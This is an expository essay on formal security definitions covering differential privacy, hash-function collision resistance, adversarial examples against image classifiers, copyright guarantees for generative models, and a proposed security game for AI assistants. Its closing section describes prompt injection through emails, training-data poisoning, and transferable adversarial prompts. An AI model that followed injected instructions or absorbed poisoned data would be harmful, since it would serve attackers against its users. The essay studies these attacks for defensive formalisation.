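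That is what the theorem guarantees, but it may not reassure Ada. She can reduce the outsider's estimate to 25 per cent by staying out, but only Byron can reduce it to 10. McSherry defended the definition by distinguishing secrets "about you" from secrets "from you". He argued that people may expect to control the data they supply, but not everything that others can infer about them, because preventing such inferences would also prevent scientific progress. This limit is reasonable for the cancer study but less convincing for a family, because Byron's record reveals almost as much about Ada as her own does.

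Researchers also disagree about whether privacy risk should be measured by comparison at all. In 2022 Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on differential privacy and favoured absolute disclosure risk, the probability that an intruder can identify a person's record and learn something sensitive from it. *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) also defended this measure but acknowledged that absolute risk is difficult to control. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) noted that many people find absolute risk more natural for making decisions, because a large relative increase may not matter if the risk is tiny. Tripling the odds raises a probability of 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but one of 30 per cent to 56 per cent. Because ε is the same in both cases, a policymaker also needs to estimate what outsiders already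 believe.

The same work describes differential privacy as comparing an adversary who has the published data with one who doesn't. That is Dalenius's comparison, which a differentially private cancer study can fail badly. If specialists can describe differential privacy this way, members of the public who hear that a survey is "private" may well expect more protection than they get.

Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Census Bureau, compared these approaches against a list of requirements. They found that no approach can meet them all, and that differential privacy's comparison meets the most and absolute risk the fewest. Absolute risk fails the requirement that an uninformative publication should count as almost harmless. If an outsider is already 95 per cent sure of Ann's race, the absolute risk is still 95 per cent after a publication that tells him nothing. An agency that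 measures absolute risk must also make assumptions about what intruders know and believe, and a new source of data may make its calculation wrong. This is a strong argument for a baseline that works for every intruder.

The overall score is weaker evidence because the two sides disagree about one of the requirements, that general conclusions, such as the link between smoking and cancer, should not count as breaches of confidentiality. Differential privacy limits how much a person's own answer could hurt her, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to answer a survey. An agency deciding whether to publish the survey has to consider the total harm. Jarmin and colleagues accept this as a separate policy question. They suggest that if the main users of a census product turned out to be foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate American elections, the Bureau would probably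 stop releasing it, even if it disclosed nothing about any individual.

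## Fixed hash functions and image classifiers: adversaries against one published object

The guarantees for encryption and private databases rely on random choices the adversary can't predict, such as a secret key or the noise in a published count. People also want guarantees about single objects that everyone can inspect and that stay the same for years, such as a hash function or an image classifier. For these objects, requiring that "no efficient adversary" can succeed creates a problem that is easy to miss.

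A cryptographic hash function H turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Digital signatures let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. To sign a long message, the signer often hashes it and signs the hash. A cheat who finds two contracts with the same hash, known as a collision, can then ask for a signature on one and attach it to the other. Users therefore want H to be collision-resistant, meaning that no efficient adversary can find a collision.

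No fixed function meets this requirement if it is taken literally. There are 2²⁵⁷ − 1 strings of at most 256 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so at least two of the strings collide. A program that prints those two strings would fit on a few lines and always win. Nobody knows how to write it, because the best method that works for every hash function has to hash about 2¹²⁸ messages, but its existence is enough to violate the definition.

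Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, called this the foundations-of-hashing dilemma. He wrote that people call a hash function collision-resistant when there is "no efficient algorithm known to man" that outputs a collision. This is a claim about people, and it can stop being true. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, parodies such claims with a definition in which SHA-512 remains collision-resistant because a leading laboratory has run out of coffee. The claim stopped being true for SHA-1, which the US standards agency NIST had adopted in the 1990s, when researchers published two different files with the same hash in 2017. A program that printed a collision had been possible all along, but nobody could write it until a collision was found.

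### Drawing a key, or stating what people know

The traditional remedy is to replace the single function with a family of functions H_K, one for each key K. Somebody draws K at random and publishes it, and the adversary then has to find a collision in that particular function. Its advantage is

P(X ≠ X′ and H_K(X) = H_K(X′)),

where X and X′ are the strings it outputs. A program can still have collisions built in, but 128-bit keys give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. If each collision worked for only one key, a program that stored a trillion of them would have the right one with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

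Semantic security avoids this problem in the same way. Each user generates a new pair of keys at random, so an eavesdropper's program can't have the secret key built in. Goldwasser makes the related point that indistinguishability compares two ways of producing strings and makes no sense for a single string, since either process could have produced it.

However, keys fit real hash functions badly. SHA-1's starting constant could count as its key, but Rogaway points out that NIST never claimed to have chosen it at random. Its hexadecimal digits, which begin 67452301 EFCDAB89, follow an obvious pattern. A method that found collisions with this constant would probably work with others too.

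Another remedy is to let the length of the hash grow and require the adversary to be one program that works for every length. Such a program can store collisions for only finitely many lengths. But the remedy doesn't work against the adversaries in Goldwasser and Micali's definition, which have a separate circuit for each length, so each circuit can store a collision for its length.

Rogaway prefers to keep the function fixed and change the theorems about it. A traditional theorem would state that if an efficient program can forge signatures on hashed messages, then an efficient program can find collisions. For a fixed function, an efficient program that finds collisions exists anyway, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the signatures. Rogaway instead writes out the procedure that turns a program that forges signatures into one that finds collisions.

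The forger A asks for signatures on messages X₁, X₂ and so on, then outputs a forged signature on a new message X*. If X* has the same hash as one of the earlier messages, the two form a collision, and a program C that runs A can print them. Otherwise A has signed a hash that the signer never signed, so a program B that runs A can forge a signature in the underlying scheme. The chances add up:

advantage of A ≤ advantage of B + advantage of C.

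If A succeeds 10 per cent of the time, either B or C succeeds at least 5 per cent of the time, and neither takes much longer than A. Anyone who has A can build B and C. Rogaway's version of the theorem applies even if the forger A is sealed inside a tamper-proof device, because B and C only need to run A.

The theorem therefore implies that as long as nobody knows how to find a collision or break the underlying scheme, nobody knows how to forge these signatures. But Rogaway doesn't define collision resistance for a fixed function or explain how to recognise a function that has it. Users still have to rely on cryptanalysts' failure to find a collision, which is the sort of evidence that once supported the Vigenère cipher.

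### From hash functions to classifiers

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "stop sign". Engineers train it by adjusting numerical weights until it labels a large set of examples well, then usually keep the weights fixed. Rogaway did not discuss classifiers, but it seems safe to extend his argument to them. If some picture makes a published classifier fail, a program that prints that picture is an efficient adversary. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so the program would be small and fast.

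"No efficient adversary can make this classifier fail" therefore means the same as "no picture makes this classifier fail", so limiting the adversary's computing power makes no difference. The limit would matter if somebody chose the classifier at random after the adversary had written its program, as with a keyed hash function. It would also matter in a claim like Rogaway's, which is about the methods people currently know.

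Since real classifiers do fail on some pictures, researchers needed another limit. In the 2010s Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could take a picture that a neural network labelled correctly, change it so slightly that people saw no difference, and get a wrong label. Most of the work that followed limited the size of the change. Write x for the list of pixel values in a picture, f for the classifier and u for a list of changes to the pixels. If f labels x correctly, then x + u is an adversarial example when

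‖u‖ ≤ b and f(x + u) ≠ f(x),

where ‖u‖ is a measure of size, called a norm, and b is the adversary's budget. The pictures within the budget form a ball around x.

Changes too small to see can add up to a different label. For example, a classifier might add the brightnesses of the first and third pixels in a four-pixel picture, subtract those of the second and fourth, and answer "stop sign" if the result is positive. If the brightnesses are 52, 50, 51 and 50, the result is 3. If the adversary lowers the first and third pixels by 1 and raises the others by 1, the result becomes 51 − 51 + 50 − 51 = −1, and the label is wrong. If the picture had 10,000 pixels, alternately added and subtracted, changes of 1 would shift the result by 10,000.

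Whether the four-pixel classifier is robust depends on the norm. If b limits the largest change to any pixel, a budget of 1 is enough to fool it. If b limits the ordinary length of u, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same attack has length √4 = 2, which exceeds a budget of 1. An adversary with that budget can lower the result by at most 2, so the classifier is safe at this picture. If b limits the number of pixels changed, a budget of 1 is enough again, because lowering the first pixel from 52 to 48 also gives −1.

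### Whether computing power matters inside the ball

Limiting the change also means the adversary has to start from a picture it did not choose, so a misclassified picture it stored in advance may be useless. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a security game for this case. A referee trains a classifier and draws a random input, and the adversary wins if it finds a misclassified input within the allowed distance of the one drawn.

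Garg and colleagues then constructed a learning problem in which only adversaries with unlimited computing power succeed. Each input carries a digital signature and a new key for checking it, encoded so that no small change can turn it into a different key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An efficient adversary that alters the rest of the input can't produce a matching signature, but one with unlimited computing power can. Limiting the adversary's computing power can therefore help a fixed classifier if the inputs themselves contain enough randomness. Real objects such as stop signs don't carry new signatures, and the paper left open whether the idea could help with practical tasks such as image classification.

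*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a reason for doubt. If an input's n features are independent and the classifier has some fixed error rate, an efficient attack can find a failure by changing on the order of √n features. For a million features, that is on the order of a thousand. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so the result doesn't settle the question for images.

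Even with an exact definition, it was hard to check whether a classifier met it. Deciding whether a neural network has an adversarial example within a given ball is NP-hard in general, so researchers usually tried particular attacks and reported how often their classifier still gave the right answer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later evaluations had found to be less robust than originally reported. The designers of these defences, like the designers of ciphers, had been misled by testing against known attacks.

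The alternative is a certificate, a proof that a particular ball of inputs contains no failure. It covers every adversary, including those with unlimited computing power. However, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that most certification methods either could not handle large datasets or needed much more computation. They also found a large gap between the changes that certificates rule out and those that known attacks need.

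### Stickers and repainted signs

A certificate's usefulness depends on the ball it covers. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), from the notes of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes a dilemma in choosing the ball's size. Stickers on a stop sign or a change in the light can exceed any plausible budget, although the sign still means "stop". But if the adversary may submit any picture, it can repaint the stop sign as a yield sign.

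The first half of the dilemma was already familiar in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the adversary receives a random picture and may change it by a small amount. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. A spammer who wants an advertisement to pass a filter can draw the image from scratch, so it doesn't need to resemble an original.

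They also pointed out that the usual norms don't match how much of a change people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but if the picture is made of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes every pixel as much as possible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning.

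Limiting attackers to a small ball of changes still has some use, because a classifier that fails under tiny changes also fails against anyone who can make larger ones. Schwinn and colleagues call these limits "tractable but incomplete", and note that without any limit an attacker could substitute another picture. Research on language models usually sets no such limit. But a classifier that is safe inside the ball may still fail when someone adds a sticker.

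The second half of the dilemma is about the winning condition. If the adversary wins whenever the label differs from that of the original picture, a classifier loses even when it correctly reads the repainted sign as "yield". If the adversary wins only when the label is wrong for the new picture, somebody must know the right label for every picture the adversary might submit. A compromise would let the adversary submit any picture of the same object, but nobody has an exact definition of "the same object".

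### Letting the classifier abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) places no limit on the adversary's inputs or computing power, but allows the classifier to decline to answer. It assumes that every input x has a correct label f(x), so the correct label for a stop sign repainted as a yield sign is "yield sign".

Their game has four steps:

1. The learner receives n labelled examples, drawn at random from ordinary inputs, and trains a classifier h.
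2. Nature draws another n ordinary inputs as a test batch.
3. The adversary, who knows h, the correct labels and the learner's program, replaces as many inputs in the batch as it likes with anything it likes.
4. The learner sees the altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to accept. It labels those with h and rejects the rest.

Gluch and colleagues call the two requirements completeness and soundness, terms from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that the learner rejects few ordinary inputs, and soundness means that it gives few wrong answers, whatever the inputs are. A learner that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so both are needed. In the 2020 paper, completeness limits the fraction of the original test batch that the learner rejects, and soundness limits the fraction of the altered batch that it labels wrongly.

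The learner avoids the weakness of a fixed hash function by deciding which inputs to accept only after it sees the batch. If it decided beforehand, the adversary could look for one accepted input that h labels wrongly and submit n copies of it, making every answer wrong. The adversary can still predict how the learner will respond to any batch, because the learner's program uses no randomness, but if the batch is full of copies of such an input, the learner will reject them.

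For example, suppose an engine vibrates dangerously within one unknown range of speeds, and the learner has a million labelled speeds, all safe. The dangerous range must lie in a single gap between two neighbouring labelled speeds, but the learner doesn't know which. It therefore rejects every gap that contains more than 1,000 of the million test speeds and answers "safe" elsewhere. If it rejects the dangerous gap, it makes no mistakes. Otherwise it makes at most 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the test speeds. The adversary can cause unnecessary rejections by overfilling safe gaps, but a million test speeds can overfill fewer than 1,000 gaps. Even if the adversary picks the gaps where ordinary speeds fall most often, only about 1 per cent of ordinary speeds fall in them.

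### Looking for two rules that disagree

For more complicated problems, the learner needs a class C of candidate rules that contains the correct one. It first trains h to fit all the labelled examples. Then it searches C for another rule that also fits them all but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs the learner still accepts. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule is left.

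The proof of soundness is short. The correct rule f is in C and fits all the labelled examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted inputs, f would be a rule of the type the learner searches for, and the search would not have stopped. The learner does not have to determine which of the two disagreeing rules is right.

Completeness holds because the learner never rejects a labelled example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a short list of rules from C describes everything the learner rejects. Ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples, so if C is simple enough, such a set that contains none of the n labelled examples is very unlikely to contain many ordinary test inputs.

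Gluch and colleagues sketch a simpler method, which rejects any input on which two rules that fit the examples disagree. It never gives a wrong answer, but in the engine example it would reject every new speed, because for each one, some rule that fits the examples puts a tiny dangerous range around that speed and another puts the range somewhere else. The 2020 method avoids this by ignoring disagreements that affect only a few test inputs.

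The simplicity of C is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For ranges on a line, d = 2, because no single range contains the first and third of three speeds but not the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the error rate and the rejection rate are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

for every batch the adversary could submit. With d = 2, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.9 per cent. Halving it takes roughly four times as many examples, whereas in ordinary learning, where the test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, twice as many are roughly enough. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra cost for every class.

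The adversary can still force the learner to reject inputs by submitting strange ones. If it replaces 30 per cent of the batch and the learner would reject 1 per cent of the ordinary inputs, the learner can end up rejecting as much as 31 per cent of the batch. A person or another system has to handle the rejected inputs.

| | Keyed hash function | Norm ball | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | every efficient algorithm | everyone | everyone |
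| Interface | the published key | the classifier, and a given picture that the adversary may change within a budget | the classifier, the learner's program, and a batch of inputs that the adversary may replace |
| Winning condition | two strings with the same hash | a wrong label | too many wrong answers, or too many rejections of ordinary inputs |
| Baseline | almost zero | the classifier's ordinary error rate | ε* |

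### What the guarantee requires

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their approach on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of the test set was ordinary letters. For the other half, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel slightly each time. SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that accepts or rejects images without access to the test batch, had an error rate of 77 per cent. The simplified version trained a second classifier to distinguish the test batch from the training examples, and rejected images that this classifier clearly identified as coming from the batch. At a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and rejections low. This was a mild test because thousands of near-copies are easy to detect, but it shows why a learner needs access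 to the test batch.

The method only works on a batch of inputs, which limits its uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the batch, like the training set, must contain on the order of d/ε² inputs. A website can check each day's uploads together, but a car approaching a stop sign has to classify the sign immediately.

The class C must also be simple and contain the correct rule. For a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, the formula requires about 800 billion labelled examples to bring ε* down to 1 per cent. The learner also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in C, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee that. If even the best rule in C is wrong 1 per cent of the time, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates both below about 3.5 per cent.

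Rejections may also affect some groups of people more than others. Earlier research found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were far less accurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers had trained them mainly on light-skinned ones. If these programs could abstain, they might reject photographs of dark-skinned people more often instead of mislabelling them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more varied examples, or not using machine learning at all.

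The most important assumption is that every input has a correct label, which depends only on the input and stays the same after training. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal images, because US law defines these by what the image contains. If the law changes, the correct labels may change too, and the guarantee no longer applies. For a filter meant to block offensive pictures, there may be no correct label, since two people can disagree about the same picture.

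## Copyright and generative models: limiting adversaries by conduct

People can also disagree about whether one work copies another, although a court eventually decides each dispute. Generative models have led researchers to write cryptographic-style definitions of copying. These models learn from a large collection of texts or pictures and then produce new ones in response to a request, called a prompt. A model may produce a near-copy of something in its training data, and it keeps no record of its outputs' sources. An artist could therefore sue a designer who used such a picture, even if the designer had never seen the original.

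To prove infringement under US law, the artist must show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Access matters because independent creation is legal. If two poets write the same poem without knowing each other's work, neither infringes. The similarity must also lie in the expression, since copyright doesn't protect ideas or facts, and usually doesn't protect style. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT passage that is instantly recognisable as an imitation of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The passage isn't in the novel, and such imitations typically don't infringe.

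### Comparison with a model that had no access

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based a definition on access and similarity. For each protected work C, they imagine a second model, safe_C, trained without C. If this model produces something like C, it does so by coincidence, like the second poet. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the main model responds to the prompt x with the output y. The main model is k-near access-free if

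p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs that resemble C gives the same limit on the probability of producing any of them. Suppose k is 10 bits and the second model would produce something similar to a certain poem with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The main model then does so with probability at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰, or about one in 10²⁷.

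The formula resembles differential privacy, but it limits only increases in probability and applies to the model's outputs, not to the model itself. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store all its training data and still meet their definition, as long as it never produced anything similar to the protected works.

Training a separate model for every work would take too much computation, so the method trains only two. It splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model has memorised a different poem, which it produces half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model produces the other's poem, so the smaller probability is zero for both poems and the combined model never produces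 either. Every other output becomes twice as likely as it was under either original model, so k = 1.

The limit gives little protection if the second model is also likely to produce the work. If a user types in a whole poem and asks for it back, both models will probably print it, and the first still meets the definition. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nobody would blame a word processor for a poem pasted into it.

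### Copying that the definition allows

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be near access-free and still let users copy its training data word for word. One of his examples uses the two-model method. Suppose training stores each work with a summary of its ideas, and the model returns the work whenever a prompt matches that summary. Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* is in the first half of the data, and a user asks for advice in rhyme about getting through life. The first model always returns the book. The second usually writes something else, and returns the book with a probability of, say, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for every output except the book, so the combined model always returns the book.

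The value of k that the method guarantees depends on the prompt. For this prompt k is 100, and the upper limit on the probability of copying is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 1, which every probability satisfies.

Requiring a small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can send many prompts. Suppose the second model always outputs a random bit, while the main model gives the correct answer 53.5 per cent of the time when a user asks for a particular bit of its training data. This satisfies the definition with k = 0.1. But a user who asks for the same bit 10,000 times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than once in ten billion attempts, and can recover the whole data set by doing this for each bit. Like ε in differential privacy, k adds up over repeated questions.

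These models are artificial, but some evidence suggests that real ones have the same weakness. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a version of this protection. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, the generator produced an infringing image 0.4 per cent of the time. Generating many images and keeping the closest raised this to 13.6 per cent. They had altered the protection method, so the experiment isn't an exact test of the original. Choosing the closest image also requires the attacker to have the original picture, which they could then copy without a model.

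Cohen's own examples avoid this second problem. He calls a training procedure tainted if one fixed user, given only the ideas of any work in the data, can copy something from the data more than 99 per cent of the time, whatever the data are. Unlike a program with a hash collision built in, this user can't know the contents of every possible data set, so the copied text must come from the model.

### Users who would not have copied anyway

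No definition can prevent copying by every user, since a user could ignore the model and type out a novel. Cohen's definition therefore covers only users whose conduct is unlikely to cause copying. His test comes from reverse engineering. A firm that wants to make a compatible product can give its engineers a description of what a competitor's product does, without giving them the product itself. Whatever they make in this "clean room" is their own work, even if it resembles the competitor's product.

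For each protected work c, imagine removing c and everything derived from it from the training data, then training a new model on the rest. A user sends this model as many prompts as she likes and produces a finished work. Write P₋c for probabilities in this clean room. She is β-blameless if, for every c and whatever else she knows,

P₋c(her work is substantially similar to c, or to a protected work outside the data) ≤ β.

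A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if, for every data set and every β-blameless user of the real model,

P(her work is substantially similar to any protected work) ≤ κ,

again whatever else she knows.

Someone who always asks for rhyming advice about life would almost certainly not get Dr. Seuss's book in the clean room. If the real model gives her the book, the training procedure isn't clean. Someone who pastes in a novel and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition guarantees nothing for that user. Cohen also proved that no tainted procedure is clean, provided that people can express the same ideas in enough dissimilar ways.

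The definition limits only how the user would behave with a model that nobody has trained. She can have any amount of computing power, send any number of prompts and own any books. Goldwasser and Micali limited what an adversary could compute, and the research on image classifiers limited how far an adversary could change a picture. In both cases, the adversary could try as hard as she liked to succeed within the limit.

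### One item for each protected work

Cohen proved that differentially private training is clean if the data set is "golden", meaning that for each protected work, at most one item in the set is that work or derives from it. A golden data set may contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the *Mona Lisa* is out of copyright.

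Removing a work and its derivatives from a golden data set removes at most one item. Under differential privacy, one item can change the probability of any result, including the user's finished work, by a factor of at most exp(ε). A user who would copy c with probability at most β in the clean room therefore copies it with probability at most exp(ε)β in reality. If the items in the data derive from N protected works, the total probability of copying is at most

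κ = (exp(ε)N + 1)β,

where the extra β covers protected works outside the data. A looser form of differential privacy, which tolerates an additional probability δ, adds Nδ.

Cohen considers a model with N = 200,000 and ε = 5. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10 per cent chance of copying, while Stephen King might accept only one in a billion. By Cohen's formula, the toast writer needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and King needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which don't follow from his formula.) He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The guarantee therefore covers the toast only if 10⁻⁹ is right, and doesn't cover King's novel at either value.

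A smaller data set gives a stronger guarantee. With N = 20,000 and ε = 1, a user with a β of 10⁻⁹ has at most about a 1 in 18,000 chance of copying. The formula also overestimates the risk because it adds up the risk for every work, even though a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

Cohen thinks a golden data set of tens of thousands of items is expensive but feasible, and that one large enough to train a general model from scratch is "hopeless". He suggests using small golden data sets to adapt existing models. But an existing model may already reproduce works from its original training data, and a clean room for the new data wouldn't prevent that. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, concluded from their experiments that using differential privacy to make a model near access-free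 "costs significantly".

### Whether blamelessness can carry a proof

Blamelessness is defined precisely enough for the proof. Once somebody has fixed the data, the training procedure, and which works derive from or resemble which others, β is a definite probability, and the proof holds for any such choices. The condition is also stricter than the everyday word suggests. An editor who pastes in whatever draft she receives and asks for corrections isn't blameless, because the draft might be a stolen novel and the condition must hold whatever she is given.

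Finding out whether a person meets the condition is much harder. To observe an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, she would have to produce about a billion works with a model that doesn't exist. Cohen admits that blamelessness is "not checkable, not even by the user". He believes he could use a chatbot without copying works he knows well, but on why users in general could do so, he writes, "I don't have a good answer."

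Goldreich argued that designers can't justify assumptions about an adversary's strategy. Such an assumption is more reasonable here because a careful user, unlike an eavesdropper, wants the guarantee to hold and can change her habits to meet its condition. The theorem gives her a reason to take care, but she can't rely on a number from it because she can't tell whether she has been careful enough.

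Since nobody can check conduct, Cohen proposes examining the training data to decide who pays for copying. The provider would pay if experts found that the copied work appeared too often in the data. Otherwise the user would pay.

*The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues) limits what the adversary knows about the work and leaves her conduct unrestricted. In its game, a referee draws a protected work from a distribution, such as the pictures that fit a certain caption. The adversary gets the model, the unrelated training data and the distribution, and must produce something within a fixed distance of the work. The baseline is her chance of success with the best guess she could make from the distribution alone, as in semantic security. Differential privacy limits her chance of success to exp(ε) times this baseline, plus δ.

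| | Near access-freeness | Clean-room protection | Reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | everyone | β-blameless users | everyone |
| Interface | one prompt and its output | any number of prompts, and any outside information | the model, the unrelated training data and partial information about the work |
| Winning condition | an output similar to a protected work | a finished work similar to any protected work | a reconstruction within a fixed distance of the work |
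| Baseline | the chance under a model trained without the work | the chance in the clean room | the best guess without the model |

The reconstruction game covers malicious users, and anyone can refute a claimed limit by demonstrating a more successful attack. But somebody has to choose the distribution. If it contains only one picture, the adversary can succeed without the model, and if it is too broad, the guarantee doesn't account for what real users know. Saha and colleagues also attacked two older models, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion, after training them further. Differential privacy made reconstruction much less successful, while a method designed for near access-freeness made little difference.

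### Similarity as a legal judgement

All three approaches need a rule for deciding when two works are substantially similar. One US appeals court asks whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find them similar in their "total concept and feel". Cohen leaves the question to the law and assumes only that an answer exists. In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022), Scheffler, Tromer and Varia tried to answer it by comparing how complex a program must be to produce the new work with and without access to the original. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues objected that this measure doesn't separate protected expression from unprotected ideas.

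A single measure of distance is unlikely to match how courts judge copying. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts first set aside the unprotected elements and then compare what remains. A news article that mainly conveys facts has "thin" protection, which covers only literal or nearly identical copying. A novel has "thick" protection, so even a thoroughly reworded version may infringe if it reproduces the story's characters and structure.

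Elkin-Koren and colleagues also argued that definitions like near access-freeness are too strict because they restrict the influence of protected works even where the law encourages it, as with ideas, parody and research. In their view, the definitions are also too lenient, because a model trained without a poem may still learn its words from another work that quotes it. Cohen replied that he wants a condition sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition can be too strict but not too lenient, so he requires golden data.

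Meeting either definition also doesn't provide a legal defence. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann pointed out that a defendant can't excuse copying by showing that he would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and says that any protection near access-freeness gives comes from similar outputs being rare. US law generally holds people liable for infringement whether or not they meant to copy, so a blameless but unlucky user might still have to pay. Cohen argues that this would sometimes be unjust.

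Both definitions also concern only what a model produces, but some lawsuits claim that the model itself is an illegal copy. A German court accepted this claim in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Haviv and colleagues deny that extracting a text from a model shows that the model stores a copy of it. They note that researchers had extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from it, and they compare a model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. Such a file contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy.

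Cohen's proof does not require calculating whether two works are similar, but whoever assembles a golden data set must decide which items derive from the same protected work before any court has considered them. Cohen argues that a golden data set will usually remain golden as copyrights expire and people create new works. But Haviv and colleagues note that a fictional character can gain protection as it becomes more developed. Two stories that once shared only an idea might then share protected expression, and a data set containing both would no longer be golden.

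## A security game for helpful and harmless AI, 2026

Developers usually want an AI assistant's answers about money, illness or a neighbour to be helpful and harmless, but no authority decides whether they are, in the way that a court can eventually decide whether one picture copies another. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) proposed a security game for these two properties. They wanted to do for AI systems what formal definitions had done for encryption.

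They call any such system an AIOracle. In its learning phase, an algorithm turns data into a model in one or more rounds. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text, then learns from labelled examples, and finally from rankings of its answers. In the inference phase, the model takes a prompt and a context and produces a result. The context is whatever else the system gives the model, such as the developer's instructions, a web page or the user's email. The result may be an answer, or code that carries out a task for the user.

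A rule φ (phi), called a predicate, takes the prompt, the context and the result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. If a user asks "What is my next meeting?", the answer "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless, so φ returns false.

### Completeness and security

A system is p-complete if, for every efficient algorithm B that picks a prompt and a context, the result satisfies φ with probability at least p. B can read the sources of the training data but doesn't receive the model. This part of the definition is meant to describe normal use.

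The security game adds an adversary, whose interface depends on four flags:

1. The referee trains the model. With the flag inject_learn, the adversary may replace the training data in a given round.
2. With see_model, the adversary receives the model. With black_box, it may send the model questions and read the answers.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, with inject_infer, a context.
4. The model produces a result. The adversary wins if φ is false, unless a second predicate, ψ (psi), classes the win as trivial.

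The adversary's advantage is

P(the adversary wins) − (1 − p),

so the baseline is the failure rate that completeness already allows. The system is secure for a given set of flags if no efficient adversary has an advantage above a chosen limit ε.

The flags let one definition cover many attacks. An adversary who hides instructions in an email that an assistant will summarise needs inject_infer, and one who publishes false web pages for a future model to learn from needs inject_learn. Without ψ, an adversary who controls all the training data could win trivially by teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Villa and colleagues don't give a general rule for ψ, but they say that it should compare the original training data with the altered data. They consider no win trivial if the adversary can't change the training data.

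### What the limit on computing power achieves

If learning and inference use no randomness, the same data always produce the same model, and the same prompt always gets the same answer. Limiting the adversary's computing power then does not help, for the same reason as with a published image classifier. If any prompt and context make the model violate φ, a short program that prints them wins every time.

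The baseline causes a further problem because the program that prints the bad prompt is also one of the algorithms B that completeness covers, so p has to be 0. The baseline is then 1, and nobody can have a positive advantage. A system therefore counts as perfectly secure whether it fails on one prompt in a trillion or on all of them. A designer could repair this by measuring p on prompts from ordinary users, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with ordinary inputs to a classifier, but the limit on computing power would still make no difference.

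Developers usually use random numbers in training, for example to set a model's initial weights. The limit on the adversary's computation can then matter, as it does for a keyed hash function, because the adversary must search the finished model for a weakness. But Villa and colleagues note that prompts found automatically against one model can transfer to others with a similar design. A company may also train a model once and sell access to it for months, and its customers need to know about that model rather than the average of the models training might have produced.

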